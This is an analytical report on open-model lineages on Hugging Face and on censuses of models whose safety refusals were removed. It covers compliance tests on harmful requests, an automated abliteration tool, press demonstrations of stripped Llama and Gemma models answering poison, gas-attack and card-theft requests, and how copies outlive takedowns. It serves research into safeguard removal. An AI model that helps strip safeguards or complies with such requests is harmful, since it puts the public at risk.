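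Language tags also narrow. Base models with large families tend to list many languages, while their fine-tunes list one or a few, most often English. Of the models that list any language, over 75% include English and 4.4% include Chinese, the second most common. Laufer and colleagues saw no similar drift towards Chinese, even though the number of Chinese base models is growing. A fine-tune of a Chinese model may therefore carry only an English tag, which does not show its origin. The tag is also a poor guide to ability, since a multilingual model fine-tuned on English text and tagged only as English may still answer in French.

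Documentation gets shorter from parent to child. Where both had a model card, the child's was about 5,000 characters shorter on average, or roughly half the length. About 30% of derivatives had cards containing a phrase such as "automatically generated". Such phrases appeared on fine-tunes and adapters but not on merges or quantized copies, so they probably come from training software. A short card has less room to describe the training data, the tests and the reasons for a change, which an investigator would want to know about each step in a lineage.

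A short, automatically generated model card can still name the parent model. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) tested this on 2,055 derivatives whose parents were known. Each method produced a ranked list of guesses, which scored 1 if the true parent came first and 0.5 if it came second. A method that used only the network of links between models averaged 0.55. Moving any model mentioned in the card's text to the top of the list raised the average to 0.83.

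### What people make and what they download

The network that Wei and colleagues built contains more adapters than any other kind of derivative, but adapters are not the most downloaded kind. For *Economies of Open Intelligence*, trained annotators classified 2,875 models that had been among the 200 most downloaded in at least one week. Together, these models made up about half of all downloads. The table gives no yearly share for fine-tuning because the study splits it across several categories.

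| Kind of derivative | Models with a declared parent, February 2026 | Share of downloads, 2023 | Share of downloads, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter | 270,177 | 6.1% | 8.8% |
| Fine-tune | 243,502 | – | – |
| Quantized copy | 124,908 | 1.1% | 12.2% |
| Merge | 14,455 | 3.8% | 1.3% |

Over the whole period from June 2020 to August 2025, 21% of these downloads went to ordinary fine-tunes, 16% to models trained further on large amounts of general text, and 4% to quantized copies. At least 7% went to models modified more than once. The growth in quantized copies fits the growth in model size. The average downloaded model grew from 827 million parameters in 2023 to about 20 billion in 2025, but the median rose only from 326 million to 406 million, so a minority of users with strong hardware account for most of the increase.

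Three organisations that repackage other developers' models for particular programs accounted for over 22% of downloads of models created between August 2024 and August 2025. They train no base models, but they influence which formats ordinary users see.

### Whose models have the most derivatives?

Most new derivatives of language models now start from Alibaba's Qwen family. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracks about 1,500 prominent open language models and assigns each to the country where its developer is headquartered. The share of new derivatives that came from Chinese base models rose from 10% in November 2023 to 70% in February 2026. By then, the European share had fallen from a peak of 58% to 4%, leaving about a quarter for the United States.

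Each of those regions has depended on very few companies. The French company Mistral's share of new derivatives reached 57% in December 2023, and Meta's peaked at 44% in August 2024, after it released Llama 3 and 3.1. The share for Alibaba's Qwen rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026, by which time Meta's had dropped to 11%. Lambert and Brand date the shift to Qwen to the release of Qwen 2.5 in September 2024. Alibaba publishes models in many sizes, including very small ones that are cheap to modify.

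Total counts change more slowly than monthly shares. Constellation Research quotes Hugging Face's report on open models, which counted 151,448 derivatives of Qwen and 82,506 of Google's models. Qwen's count was 2.6 times Meta's, which puts Meta at about 58,000. Between 180 and 210 new Qwen derivatives appeared each day through the first seven months of 2026, so at least a quarter of the total was less than eight months old. Alibaba claims more than 300,000 derivatives, according to Fortune (2026), which dates the Hugging Face report to 14 August. Alibaba's figure might be higher because it counts derivatives of derivatives or includes other hubs.

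Unsloth placed third in Hugging Face's ranking because of its converted copies of other developers' models. When someone fine-tunes Unsloth's copy of a Qwen model, the tag may list Unsloth as the parent. Qwen's share therefore depends on whether models are traced only to their nearest parent or back to the original.

The choice of which models to count matters just as much. Lambert and Brand leave out image generators, derivatives with five or fewer downloads, and copies that only repackage a model for home use. But the model with the most children in Laufer and colleagues' data was an image generator, FLUX.1-dev, from the German company Black Forest Labs.

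Rankings by downloads are less lopsided. Lambert and Brand put the total for their models at over 3 billion between November 2023 and March 2026, though their regional figures add up to only 2.04 billion: 1.15 billion for China, 723 million for the United States and 163 million for Europe. *Economies of Open Intelligence* covers every type of model and ranks countries by uploader instead of by the base model's developer. Among models created in the year to August 2025, China had 17.1% of downloads and the United States 15.8%. More than half went to uploads not tied to any one country, with 33.8% going to individuals with no stated affiliation and 23.8% to international or online groups. China's lead is therefore in the base models that people start from.

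The number of derivatives also doesn't show how widely a developer's models are used. In January 2026, a few very large models from DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, processed 31% of the open-model text on the hosting service OpenRouter, but hardly anyone can afford to modify models of that size.

### What declared lineage misses

Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TensorDex*, checked all 2,751,212 model repositories on Hugging Face in March 2026 and found usable information about the parent model in 25.8% of them. Some of the rest are base models with no parent, but the field for naming one is also optional and, as *modelDNA* (2026) points out, nobody verifies it. Even among the fifth of models with the most downloads, 54.3% lacked this information, as did over 88% of the less popular majority.

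The gaps probably affect some kinds of derivative more than others. An adapter's configuration file normally names the base model it needs, and Wei and colleagues used that file when the tags were empty. A full fine-tune or a merge works even if its base model isn't recorded, so part of the adapters' lead in the table above may reflect better records.

Some declared parents are wrong or unusable. Lan and colleagues note that users often copy metadata from another repository or edit it so that it no longer shows the true lineage. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) filtered out models listed as their own parent, and parents given only as a generic name or as a folder on the uploader's computer. Comparing the models' weights can recover some of the missing links.

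Deleted models create another kind of gap in the family trees. The download histories in *Economies of Open Intelligence* cover only models that were still public when the researchers collected the data, so a model that thousands of people downloaded before its removal does not appear. If the missing model was in the middle of a lineage, the parent listed for its descendants no longer exists, and the tree splits in two. Measuring how often this happens would require comparing snapshots of the data taken at different times, so someone would have to keep the old ones.

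Hugging Face doesn't record private copies. A company can download a base model once, fine-tune it for thousands of employees and publish nothing, and Hugging Face will count one download and no derivatives. Lambert and Brand add that cloud services keep their own copies and that other hubs, such as China's ModelScope, have traffic they can't see. They argue that the broad trends hold despite these gaps, because their usage data from other sources moves in the same direction. That argument is reasonable for a shift as large as Qwen's, but less reassuring for counts of rarer derivatives, such as safeguard-removed models, whose makers may have their own reasons for leaving the field blank.

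## How many shared models have had their safeguards removed?

Researchers have counted between about 8,600 and 12,400 entries on Hugging Face for language models without safeguards, depending on the date and the definition. Most are compressed copies, and leaving them out reduces each count to roughly 3,000 to 4,000.

People who remove a model's safeguards may leave the parent field blank, but they usually advertise the change in the name, tags or model card so that people looking for such a model can find it. All three censuses therefore began largely with a search for words that suggest the safeguards were removed, but the researchers then handled the results very differently.

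### Three ways of counting

Bahrad Sokhansanj, a researcher at Drexel University, used the simplest method in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, searching model names, tags and model cards for 18 terms, including "uncensored", "jailbreak", "unsafe" and "roleplay". A program then removed models that don't write text, such as image generators and speech systems, but kept doubtful cases. On 9 September 2025 this left 8,608 repositories from 1,303 accounts. Sokhansanj did not check each one to see whether its maker had changed any safeguards.

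The most recent census is *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) by 10a Labs, an AI security company. The company searched for 55 terms, some of them in Chinese and Japanese, and collected every repository from 15 accounts already known for models with their safeguards removed. It then had GPT-5, a language model, sort the 17,727 candidates, and GPT-5 rejected 30.3% as false hits. The remaining 12,360 repositories, published between January 2024 and early March 2026, consisted of 3,471 original safeguard-removed models, 8,164 compressed copies, 547 merges and 178 datasets for training such models.

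*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) counted 11,598 models without safeguards, aiming to include those whose descriptions don't mention safeguards. The researchers gathered 17,104 models, with data up to 1 July 2025. Most came from a search for 15 terms such as "uncensored" and "NSFW". Searches for the names of well-known open models added 1,566 results, and smaller numbers came from an online directory and from web applications that seemed to use unfiltered models. The researchers then used the connections between models to decide which ones lacked safeguards.

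### How labels spread through a graph

The method judges a model by the base model and dataset used to make it. If someone takes a model without safeguards and fine-tunes it on a dataset full of harmful text, the result probably has no safeguards either, even if its model card doesn't mention them.

Lin and colleagues first drew a graph with a point for each of the 17,104 models and 1,309 datasets linked to them. An arrow runs from a parent model or dataset to whatever someone made from it by training, merging, compressing, editing or copying. A separate language model turned each point's description, declared parents and settings into a list of 4,096 numbers, so points with similar descriptions have similar lists.

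The researchers next assigned seed labels, marking 1,218 models as uncensored and another 1,218 as safeguarded. Of the uncensored models, 352 came from the online directory and 866 were picked at random from models whose uploaders had tagged them as uncensored. The safeguarded models came from companies and other established organisations, and two reviewers had to agree that each model's description mentioned safety training. The researchers also labelled 171 datasets: 39 with refusals removed, 50 containing harmful text and 82 that had been moderated.

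A neural network called a graph attention network then mixed each point's numbers with those of its neighbours. If h is a point's original list, its new list is

h′ᵥ = Σ αᵥᵤ W hᵤ

where the sum runs over the neighbours u of the point v. W is a grid of weights that the network learns. The attention scores α add up to 1 and determine how much each neighbour counts, and the network learns how to set those too.

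In a simplified example, each list is a single number, where +1 suggests no safeguards and −1 suggests safeguards. W leaves the numbers unchanged, and the point counts as one of its own neighbours. A model with an uninformative card starts at 0, its parent at 0.6 and its training dataset at 0.9. If the attention scores are 0.2 for the model itself, 0.3 for the parent and 0.5 for the dataset, the model's new number is 0.2 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.63, which suggests no safeguards.

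The software trained the network to reproduce the seed labels as closely as possible. It then gave each unlabelled model a probability of being censored and a probability of being uncensored, and assigned the label with the higher probability.

Lin and colleagues split the seeds into five parts and tested the network on each part after training it on the other four. It labelled 98.85% of the models correctly, compared with 74% for keyword matching and 85% for a Llama model that read the descriptions. The network's accuracy is impressive, but the test was fairly easy. The uncensored seeds were mostly models that their uploaders had described as uncensored, and the safeguarded seeds came from organisations that had documented their safety training. Models between these extremes are harder to label, such as an official base model that never had any safety training. The test may also have been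 easier because it included compressed copies of models the network had trained on.

The researchers also ran 12 models drawn at random from each of four groups (fine-tuned, directly edited, merged and compressed), along with the parents of those 48. Their method had labelled 84 of these models uncensored and 22 safeguarded. Each model received 55 harmful requests, five from each of 11 categories such as malware and fraud. A program counted a reply as an answer if it contained none of 227 stock refusal phrases. The uncensored group answered 69.3% of the requests on average, and the safeguarded group 23.1%.

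Lin and colleagues report that their test confirmed all 84 models as uncensored. They don't give the minimum score a model needed to count as uncensored, and on average the 84 still refused nearly a third of the requests. The test shows that the two groups behave very differently. It is weaker evidence for the total, because compressed copies make up three quarters of the 11,598 models but only a quarter of the 48 drawn at random. Even a simple random sample of 84 with no mistakes would be compatible with an error rate of up to 3.5%, or about 400 models.

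### Why do the totals differ?

Much of the disagreement is about what to count. Sokhansanj's search would include a role-play model even if its maker had only trained it to stay in character and left its refusals intact. His paper doesn't give the number of repositories, out of 8,608, that matched only the term "roleplay", but someone could work it out from his published data, which keeps the results for each search term separate.

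Lin and colleagues counted any model without adequate safeguards, whether or not anyone had removed them. Their list begins in March 2022 with models that predate ChatGPT, such as EleutherAI's GPT-J. It also includes Mistral-7B-v0.1, a base model that Mistral released without moderation and that had almost 20 million downloads. This definition makes sense in a study of crime, since a criminal doesn't care whether a model lost its safeguards or never had any, but it is misleading as a measure of how many models had their safeguards removed. The average of 15,461 downloads per model implies about 179 million downloads, and a third of those went to five models published by Mistral and EleutherAI themselves.

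The sorting is the weak point in the 10a Labs census. GPT-5 went through the candidates once, and nobody compared its decisions with a person's, so the error rate is unknown. If 5% of the entries it kept were wrong, the total would be about 600 too high, and it may have missed others. GPT-5 did very well when Sokhansanj used it to grade models' replies, but judging from an incomplete model card whether someone has removed safeguards is a different task. The total also includes 178 datasets, which aren't models, and removing them leaves 12,182 entries.

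The time windows also differ. 10a Labs left out everything before 2024 but included the months after late 2025, when monthly output rose sharply.

The totals are closer once the copies are gone:

| | *Uncensored AI in the Wild* | Lin and colleagues | 10a Labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | up to 9 September 2025 | March 2022 to 1 July 2025 | January 2024 to early March 2026 |
| How they decided | search terms and a filter for text models | labels spread through a graph | sorting by GPT-5 |
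| Total | 8,608 | 11,598 | 12,360 |
| Compressed copies | at least 4,609 | 8,647 | 8,164 |
| Everything else, without datasets | at most 3,999 | 2,951 | 4,018 |

The last row is still a rough guide. Its figure for Sokhansanj's census excludes repositories with GGUF files but not copies in other compressed formats, and it includes his role-play models. Its figure for Lin and colleagues' list includes unaltered base models. But three groups using different methods all found a few thousand distinct models, which is more informative than any one of the headline totals.

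A much-quoted press figure fits these counts. *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (WXXI News, May 2026) reports over 6,000 "abliterated" models on Hugging Face, up from about 600 in 2024. Abliteration edits a model's weights directly instead of retraining it, so the figure leaves out models altered by other methods. It probably includes many copies, because a copy usually keeps the original's name. If each original had 2.4 copies, the average in the 10a Labs census, 6,000 entries would represent about 1,800 originals.

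The tenfold rise is therefore a rise in the number of models carrying one label. Some of it must come from people switching from older methods to abliteration, since the same news report cites research that abliterated models now outnumber those altered by all other methods. Lin and colleagues, who counted compressed copies separately, had found only 548 abliterated models by July 2025.

All of these counts are small relative to the total number of models on Hugging Face. The 12,182 models found by 10a Labs are about 0.4% of the 2.75 million model repositories that Lan and colleagues counted in March 2026. Sokhansanj's 8,608 were about the same share six months earlier, when the hub was smaller. The share would be higher if only language models were counted.

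### Do the models comply with harmful requests?

A label is only the uploader's claim, so Sokhansanj tested 20 of the modified models and five unmodified ones by giving each 50 unsafe requests. GPT-5 graded the replies. On average, the modified models complied with 80.0% of the requests and the unmodified ones with 19.2%.

One control model raised the second figure considerably. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a small model that DeepSeek trained to imitate its large one, complied with 39% of the requests as released. The other four controls averaged about 14%. Evidently, an official release can have weak safeguards before anyone modifies it.

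The grading seems sound. Sokhansanj labelled 300 replies himself, and GPT-5's labels for whether the model had complied matched his in 99.7% of cases. Llama 3.3's matched in only 68.3%, so the choice of grader matters a lot. The preprint of *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, posted a month before the published version, gave different averages, 74.1% and 18.8%. 10a Labs quotes the preprint's figure for the modified models.

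The average for all 8,608 repositories in the collection could well be lower than 80%. Sokhansanj's selection program favoured large and recent models, although he argues that the 20 it chose cover the main families and sizes. None of the 20 has fewer than 14 billion parameters, while the most common size in the collection is about 8 billion. Half have Qwen in their names, but derivatives of Llama were the largest group in the collection, with 4,386 repositories, and the modified Llama models in the test were among the least compliant. To be selected, a model also had to look as though someone had modified it, which would exclude an ordinary role-play model.

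Sokhansanj had DeepSeek's R1 model draft the requests and then edited them, partly to avoid using published test sets that the makers of modified models might have trained on. Nearly half the requests concern Chinese regulations. Those classed as unsafe include both a poem praising Tibetan independence and a phishing script aimed at elderly people. The gap doesn't depend on the political requests, though. Compliance with plainly harmful instructions rose from almost zero to over 75%, although that category had only three requests. Compliance rose least for requests that called for biased or discriminatory answers.

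Lin and colleagues' test has the advantage that they ran the altered models and their own parents:

| How the maker produced the model | Requests answered by the altered models | Requests answered by their parents |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 77.6% | 20.6% |
| Direct editing of the weights | 68.0% | 12.5% |
| Merging | 65.8% | 62.5% |
| Compression | 68.1% | 71.9% |

Each row has only 12 altered models, but the large differences are hard to explain by chance. Fine-tuning and direct editing removed refusals, while merged and compressed models mostly behaved like their parents. Compressing a model that has lost its safeguards doesn't restore them, which partly answers a question left open by Kurt's tests of quantized Llama models. The compressed models in this test mostly had parents without working safeguards, so the results can't show whether compression weakens intact safeguards.

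Counting refusal phrases is a crude way to measure compliance, because it misses refusals in unusual words and counts full answers that include a stock warning as refusals. These errors may explain some odd results, such as the uncensored models answering 89% of requests about malware but only 40% of those for adult content, which many of these models were made to produce.

Neither test checked whether the answers were correct. Nobody followed the instructions, ran the malicious code or asked a chemist to check a recipe. A confident answer with invented ingredients therefore counts as compliance, and in Sokhansanj's test even partial compliance counts. Lin and colleagues also had two language models score each reply for harmfulness from 1 to 5, and the uncensored models averaged above 4. But a language model can give a high score to instructions that would fail.

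One of Sokhansanj's main findings is that there was no general link between a model's size and how often it complied. Some of his 14-billion-parameter models complied as often as much larger ones. A small model can therefore lose its refusals as completely as a large one, though it may not know as much about making malware. Sokhansanj also writes that modified models perform about as well as the originals on harmless tasks, but he didn't test them on any. His own evidence is that only 2.6% of the modified models' replies were nonsense and 0.6% were errors.

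The danger of a correct answer depends on what the person asking could already do or find elsewhere, which a compliance rate doesn't measure. Inaccurate replies can also do harm. Samuel Hunter, a scientist at a terrorism research centre in Nebraska, told WXXI News that some of these models give cheerful encouragement to a user who proposes to build a bomb, and he worried about the effect on someone with no other social contact.

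### Which models do people download?

Sokhansanj found 43.1 million downloads for his whole collection, but had no figures for about a tenth of the repositories. One popular unmodified model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had 38.4 million downloads.

The top five accounts received 60.6% of the downloads, the top ten 76.8% and the top twenty 85.8%. The paper's abstract attributes the 60.6% to the "top 5%" of accounts, which can't be right. Five percent of the 1,303 accounts is 65, and since these include the top twenty, their share must be at least 85.8%. 10a Labs repeats the mistake and also misreports the share of downloads as a share of models.

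The busiest account mainly converts other people's models and specializes in quantized (compressed) files. It hosted 18.5% of the repositories and received 9.2 million downloads, or 21.5% of the total. Sokhansanj also reports that quantized versions made up 47.5% of repositories but only 10.1% of downloads. These results are hard to reconcile, because 10.1% of the 43.1 million total downloads is about 4.4 million, less than half of what this one account received. Sokhansanj read the format from labels and warns that this is only indicative. His conclusion that people mostly download full-precision models and make little use of compressed ones therefore needs better evidence.

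Download counts don't show how many people use a model. A person who starts a fresh cloud machine every day may download the same model each time, while someone who copies the file from a friend isn't counted. The counts also leave out use through hosting services, but such use was probably small in 2025. Sokhansanj found only one model with its safeguards removed among the 529 offered by the hosting service OpenRouter.

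### Where do the base models come from?

Chinese base models accounted for 1% of new repositories in the 10a Labs census in the first quarter of 2024 and 55% in the second quarter of 2025. Since then their share has ranged from 43% to 51%, close to that of Western models. Over the whole period, 38% of the safeguard-removed models had a Chinese base and 57% had a Western one. Qwen made up 80% of the Chinese group, and Llama made up 52% of the Western group.

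Sokhansanj's data show the same shift. Qwen's share of his collection rose from 16.6% before March 2025 to 32.1% afterwards, and the share of Google's Gemma rose from 4.2% to 11.9%.

10a Labs attributes the change to how widely Qwen is used. A comparison with other derivatives supports this. Lambert and Brand found that 70% of all new language-model derivatives in February 2026 were based on Chinese models, well above the share among models with safeguards removed. If the people removing safeguards especially preferred Chinese models, the Chinese share should be higher among their models than among derivatives overall. The comparison is imperfect because 10a Labs counted copies that only repackage a model, while Lambert and Brand left them out. One heavily copied release can therefore affect 10a Labs' figures for a whole quarter.

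People don't seem to choose models to modify because their safeguards are weak. In Sokhansanj's test, the unmodified Qwen models complied with even fewer unsafe requests than the unmodified Llama model. He suggests that strong safeguards may have put people off Microsoft's Phi family, whose share of his collection fell from 3.5% to 1.4%. But none of the 20 modified models he tested was a Phi model, and Phi may simply have fewer users who want to modify it.

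## What changed when removing safeguards was automated?

Until late 2025, removing a model's safeguards usually took some knowledge of how language models work internally. Then a programmer published a tool that automated the process. Over the next few months, new models with their safeguards removed appeared on Hugging Face almost four times as fast as before. The tool probably caused much of that increase, but its exact share is hard to work out because output was already growing and many uploaders don't record how they made a model.

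### Before and after

In its census of models with their safeguards removed, 10a Labs found none made with the tool in October 2025 and 132 in November. The table compares the 22 months before November with the four and a half months that followed. It covers only original models, not compressed copies.

| | January 2024 to October 2025 | November 2025 to early March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New originals per month | about 89 | about 338 |
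| Made with the tool, per month | 0 | about 183 |
| Made by other or unknown means, per month | about 89 | about 155 |
| Producers found by the end of the period | roughly 640 | 1,055 |

The two middle figures for the later period are estimates, calculated by multiplying the average monthly output by 54%, the tool's share of new originals in early 2026.

The number of producers is a running total, so it could only go up, but it rose faster after the tool appeared, by about 92 a month compared with about 29 before. 10a Labs credits the tool with this growth, but based on its own figures, the tool appears to explain less than half of it. The tool accounted for 54% of output in the later period, or about 820 models. People who used it made 4.6 models each on average, so those models came from roughly 180 accounts. Even if all 180 were new producers, about 235 other new producers either used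 something else or didn't mention the tool.

Users of the tool were also more likely to make more than one model. About 49% stopped after one, compared with 69–75% of people who used fine-tuning methods. This is consistent with each additional model taking little effort. But the first people to adopt a new tool are often enthusiasts who would have made several models anyway, and a few very active accounts raise the average. One of these accounts used the tool on 72 different families of base model in 79 days.

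The first jump probably came from people like this. According to research by the AI security company Alice, cited by the American broadcaster NPR in a report that WXXI News republished, the tool began to gain popularity in February 2026. By then, it had accounted for more than half of the new originals in one month.

### The developer's claims and the press tests

*AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, a May 2026 Financial Times article carried by the Irish Times, contains most of what the tool's developer has claimed about it. He said that people had used the tool to make more than 3,500 models, that these had been downloaded 13 million times, and that he had removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. The article includes no independent check of these claims.

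The figure of 3,500 models is plausible if it includes copies. The census implies about 820 originals by early March, and perhaps 1,200 or 1,300 by May if the pace held. That is far below 3,500, but originals in the census had an average of 2.4 compressed copies each. Including copies at that rate would bring the total to around 4,000. The download figure works out to about 3,700 per model, somewhat below the average of about 5,000 in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*.

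The 90 minutes, if accurate, is how long the person who knows the tool best took. Still, it matters that anyone can do this on the day of a release, because a developer who discovers a week later that an open-weight model is more dangerous than expected would be too late to keep an altered version from circulating.

For the same article, the Financial Times and Alice ran their own tests. The newspaper used the tool to remove the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, without specialist hardware. The altered model then answered questions the original had refused, including one about the lethal dose of a poison. An altered version of Google's Gemma 3 answered a question about a gas attack, wrote code for stealing card details and produced stories describing child sexual abuse. The article doesn't say whether the same tool was used to alter Gemma.

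These tests are good evidence that a non-specialist can now remove a model's safeguards quickly, but much weaker evidence of how dangerous the modified models are. The Irish Times doesn't report the number of requests, the compliance rate or whether anyone checked the answers. Toxicology references also publish lethal doses, so the response to the poison question shows little more than that the model no longer refused to answer it. The larger compliance tests by Sokhansanj and by Lin and colleagues don't cover models modified with the tool, because both took place before it existed.

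Google replied that the removal of safeguards was "a known technical challenge facing all open models" and that it tests its models rigorously before release. Meta declined to comment.

The tool mainly removed the need to learn how to strip a model's safeguards. Noam Schwartz, Alice's chief executive, told NPR that this had once been work for a senior data scientist at a leading laboratory, and that anyone with a $400 laptop could now do it. He exaggerates the earlier difficulty, since roughly 640 accounts had managed it by October 2025. It was not very expensive either. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* cites a team that used technology available in 2024 to remove most of the protections from a 70-billion-parameter model for under $200.

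The developer defends his work much as the members of the deepfake project defended theirs. He told NPR that AI models are tools, comparable to a search engine, and objected that a very small group of companies decides what is acceptable.

*House Lawmakers Get a Chilling Demo of 'Jailbroken' AI* (Nickel, 2026) describes a closed-door briefing in April, shortly before the press tests, at which members of Congress questioned altered models. The researchers came from NCITE, a counterterrorism centre in Nebraska, and returned in September for a second demonstration. In NCITE's research, an ordinary model refused to plan an attack on a public celebration, while an altered one gave step-by-step instructions. That comparison shows the effect of removing safeguards by any method, so it is little evidence of what automation changed.

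Public counts of "abliterated" models, whose safeguards have been removed, conflict. NPR reported over 6,000 in May, but NCITE (2026) put the number at more than 5,000 in September and described it as steadily rising. The two must have counted differently.

### Did the tool replace older methods?

Total output rose, whereas it would have stayed flat if the tool had only given existing producers an easier way to make the same models. The 132 models made with the tool in November were 55.5% of that month's originals, so the total was about 238. The other 106 were made by other or unknown means, slightly more than the earlier average of 89. Over the whole later period, this remainder averaged about 155 a month.

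On these figures, the tool added to output without displacing other modified models. The monthly total rose by 249 models, of which 183 (73%) were made with the tool. Something else must explain the other 66.

However, the remainder includes models whose makers didn't say what they used. 10a Labs identified the method from each repository's description. Over the whole census, 21% of originals gave no sign of the method, and another 17% indicated a general method but no particular tool. If the same 38% applied in the later period, about 128 of the 155 models a month could have been made with or without the tool. If just over half of those 128 were made with it, output by other means would have fallen below its old average. For November alone, that would take about a fifth of the unrecorded models.

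So the case against replacement is fairly weak, but there is a stronger case that the tool raised total output, because any unrecorded use would only increase the tool's share of the rise.

### What else was growing?

An average of 89 a month over 22 months can hide a steep rise. If output had risen in a straight line from 20 a month in January 2024 to 158 in October 2025, the average would still be 89. But the later 155 a month made by other means would then represent no growth, and November's 106 would be a clear drop. In that case, the tool would have replaced some older work in its first month and would account for all of the later rise above October's level. The most informative comparison would be with September and October 2025 alone.

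The total number of models on Hugging Face was also growing, and nearly doubled in a year (Hugging Face, 2026). The midpoints of the two periods in the table are about 13 months apart, so if safeguard-removed models had only kept pace with the hub, there would have been very roughly 190 new originals a month in the later period. The actual figure was about 150 higher.

*Uncensored AI in the Wild* tracked monthly uploads to the end of August 2025 and found that growth was strongest in the second half of 2024, then slowed shortly before the tool appeared. Its monthly figures include compressed copies and role-play models, so they may not match the trend in originals. If originals also slowed, the estimate of 190 without the tool is too high, and the tool's effect was larger than 150 a month.

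New base models are a more serious alternative explanation. Sokhansanj noticed that earlier jumps tended to follow major releases, and he linked the slowdown to a shortage of notable new models. Several came out after the tool did. Lambert and Brand date Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family, which ranges from small to very large models, to February 2026. Its release could have increased output in the last few weeks of the census, but it can't explain November's output. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash came out in December 2025, but with 309 billion parameters it was too large for most hobbyists to modify.

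General interest in open models was also rising quickly. Cumulative downloads of the models that Lambert and Brand track grew sixfold in the year to March 2026. If people removed safeguards in proportion to downloads, that growth could explain the whole increase without any tool. But the growth in uploads is a better guide, because automated systems account for many downloads and downloading a model takes far less effort than altering one.

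Altered models may also have become easier to count. The census began by searching for words that suggest a model was altered, and people who use a well-known tool may mention it. At least one company sells access to a model with the tool's name in its title. If producers before November were more likely to upload altered models without saying so, the census would have missed more of the early ones and overstated the increase.

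None of these explanations accounts well for the timing. The share of new originals made with the tool rose from zero to more than half in a single month, and that month's total was well above even the 158 in the example of a steep climb. The tool probably added between 150 and 250 originals a month. Counting ordinary derivatives, such as medical or translation models, over the same months would narrow this range, because new base models should also increase their number, while the tool should not.

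### Why did applications grow earlier?

Growth in new software built on safeguard-removed models followed a different timetable. It began to accelerate in mid-2025, several months before the tool appeared, so the tool can't have started the acceleration. 10a Labs found about 30 such projects a month on GitHub in mid-2024 and between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025.

10a Labs attributes the growth to Ollama, a program that runs models at home with a single command. Ollama was not new, but its library of ready-to-run models, 10a Labs argues, had matured by mid-2025. Of the projects 10a Labs found, 43% mention Ollama in their documentation and only 14% mention downloading a model directly from Hugging Face. 30% of the projects use one long-established family of altered models, which Ollama offers by default. Programmers seem to have chosen whichever existing models were easiest to install.

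This explanation fits the evidence, though "matured" is hard to date, and a project that mentions Ollama in its documentation might have existed without it. AI coding assistants may also have made small applications of every kind quicker to write.

Ollama is widely used. *Silent Brothers*, a study by SentinelLABS and the internet-scanning company Censys, found 175,000 publicly reachable computers running open models, and most of them used the same handful of models in identical formats. The study covers open models in general and doesn't show when this use began to grow, but it supports the idea that people settle on a few convenient models.

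An application usually needs only one suitable model, so hundreds more make little difference to a programmer who already has one that works. The tool could matter more when a much better base model comes out, because an altered version can then be ready the same day. The application figures end in late 2025, too soon after the tool's release to show whether this has happened.

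## Why do copies survive when a platform removes a model?

Copies survive mainly because most people who make safeguard-removed models don't spread them themselves. Once a model is public, other accounts convert it to run on home computers and upload the converted version under their own names, and other platforms copy it from there. Deleting the original leaves these copies in place. Hugging Face could search for the remaining copies, but its rules don't clearly ban such models, and it acts mostly on reports from users.

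### Producers and redistributors

10a Labs counted at least 1,055 accounts that made original safeguard-removed models (producers) and at least 1,011 that repackaged them in compressed formats (redistributors). Only 24% of the producers, about 250 accounts, were also redistributors.

Many people produce these models, and 61% of them published just one. The 22 most active producers made 31% of the originals. Redistribution is much more concentrated:

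| Redistributor | Compressed copies | Share of all copies | Safeguard-removed models as a share of its output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team that takes public requests | 2,905 | 36% | 80% |
| Account that chose models by keyword | 936 | 11% | 74% |
| Bulk converter | 364 | 4% | 6% |
| Volunteer group that converts models for Apple computers | 218 | 3% | 45% |
| Three-person conversion service | 127 | 2% | low |

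The first three made 52% of the 8,164 copies. The bulk converter describes itself as part of the first team, so two groups may have made that 52%.

The largest redistributor works partly on request. A user posts a message naming a model, and the team's semi-automated system converts it and uploads the compressed files. The team's request pages hold about 3,000 discussions. The second account looked for models whose names or descriptions contained words that suggest missing safeguards. 10a Labs saw no explicit coordination between redistributors and producers. Redistributors don't need any, because they can convert a model using only its public weights. A producer can delete the original upload but has no control over copies that others have converted.

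On average, each original had 2.4 compressed copies, but some had far more. Other accounts made about 1,800 copies of one producer's 192 originals, more than nine each, while originals from all other producers averaged 1.9. A company that sells access to AI models commissioned a model with its safeguards removed from a well-known producer, and community accounts made 73 copies of it.

A compressed copy is an imperfect backup because nobody can recover the exact original weights from it. This matters to someone who wants to modify the model further, but Kurt's tests of a quantized Llama model suggest that people who only want answers lose little down to about 4 bits per weight.

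### How much do extra copies help?

Suppose a platform decides to remove a model, and finds and deletes each repository that holds it with probability 0.9, independently of the others. If there are n repositories, the chance that at least one survives is

1 − 0.9ⁿ

A model survives 10% of the time if it is in a single repository, 27% if it has 3 copies, and 65% if it has 10. An original with the average number of conversions is in three or four repositories, and one by the producer who made 192 originals is in about ten. To reduce the survival rate of a model with 10 copies to about 10%, the platform would have to catch each copy 99% of the time, rather than 90%.

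Using the average number of copies overstates survival if the copies are concentrated on a few models. For example, if four originals in five have no copies and the fifth has twelve, the average is still 2.4. The first four survive 10% of the time and the fifth 75%, for an average of 23%, but the formula gives 30% if every original has 2.4 copies. 10a Labs doesn't say how many originals had no copies.

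The larger problem is the assumption that copies are removed independently. A few accounts hold many of the copies, and a platform can suspend a whole account at once. If ten copies belong to three accounts, and the platform suspends each account with probability 0.9, the model survives 27% of the time, as it would with only three copies. If a single decision covers all ten, the model survives 10% of the time. Concentration makes copies easier to remove if the platform is willing to suspend accounts and not just remove individual files.

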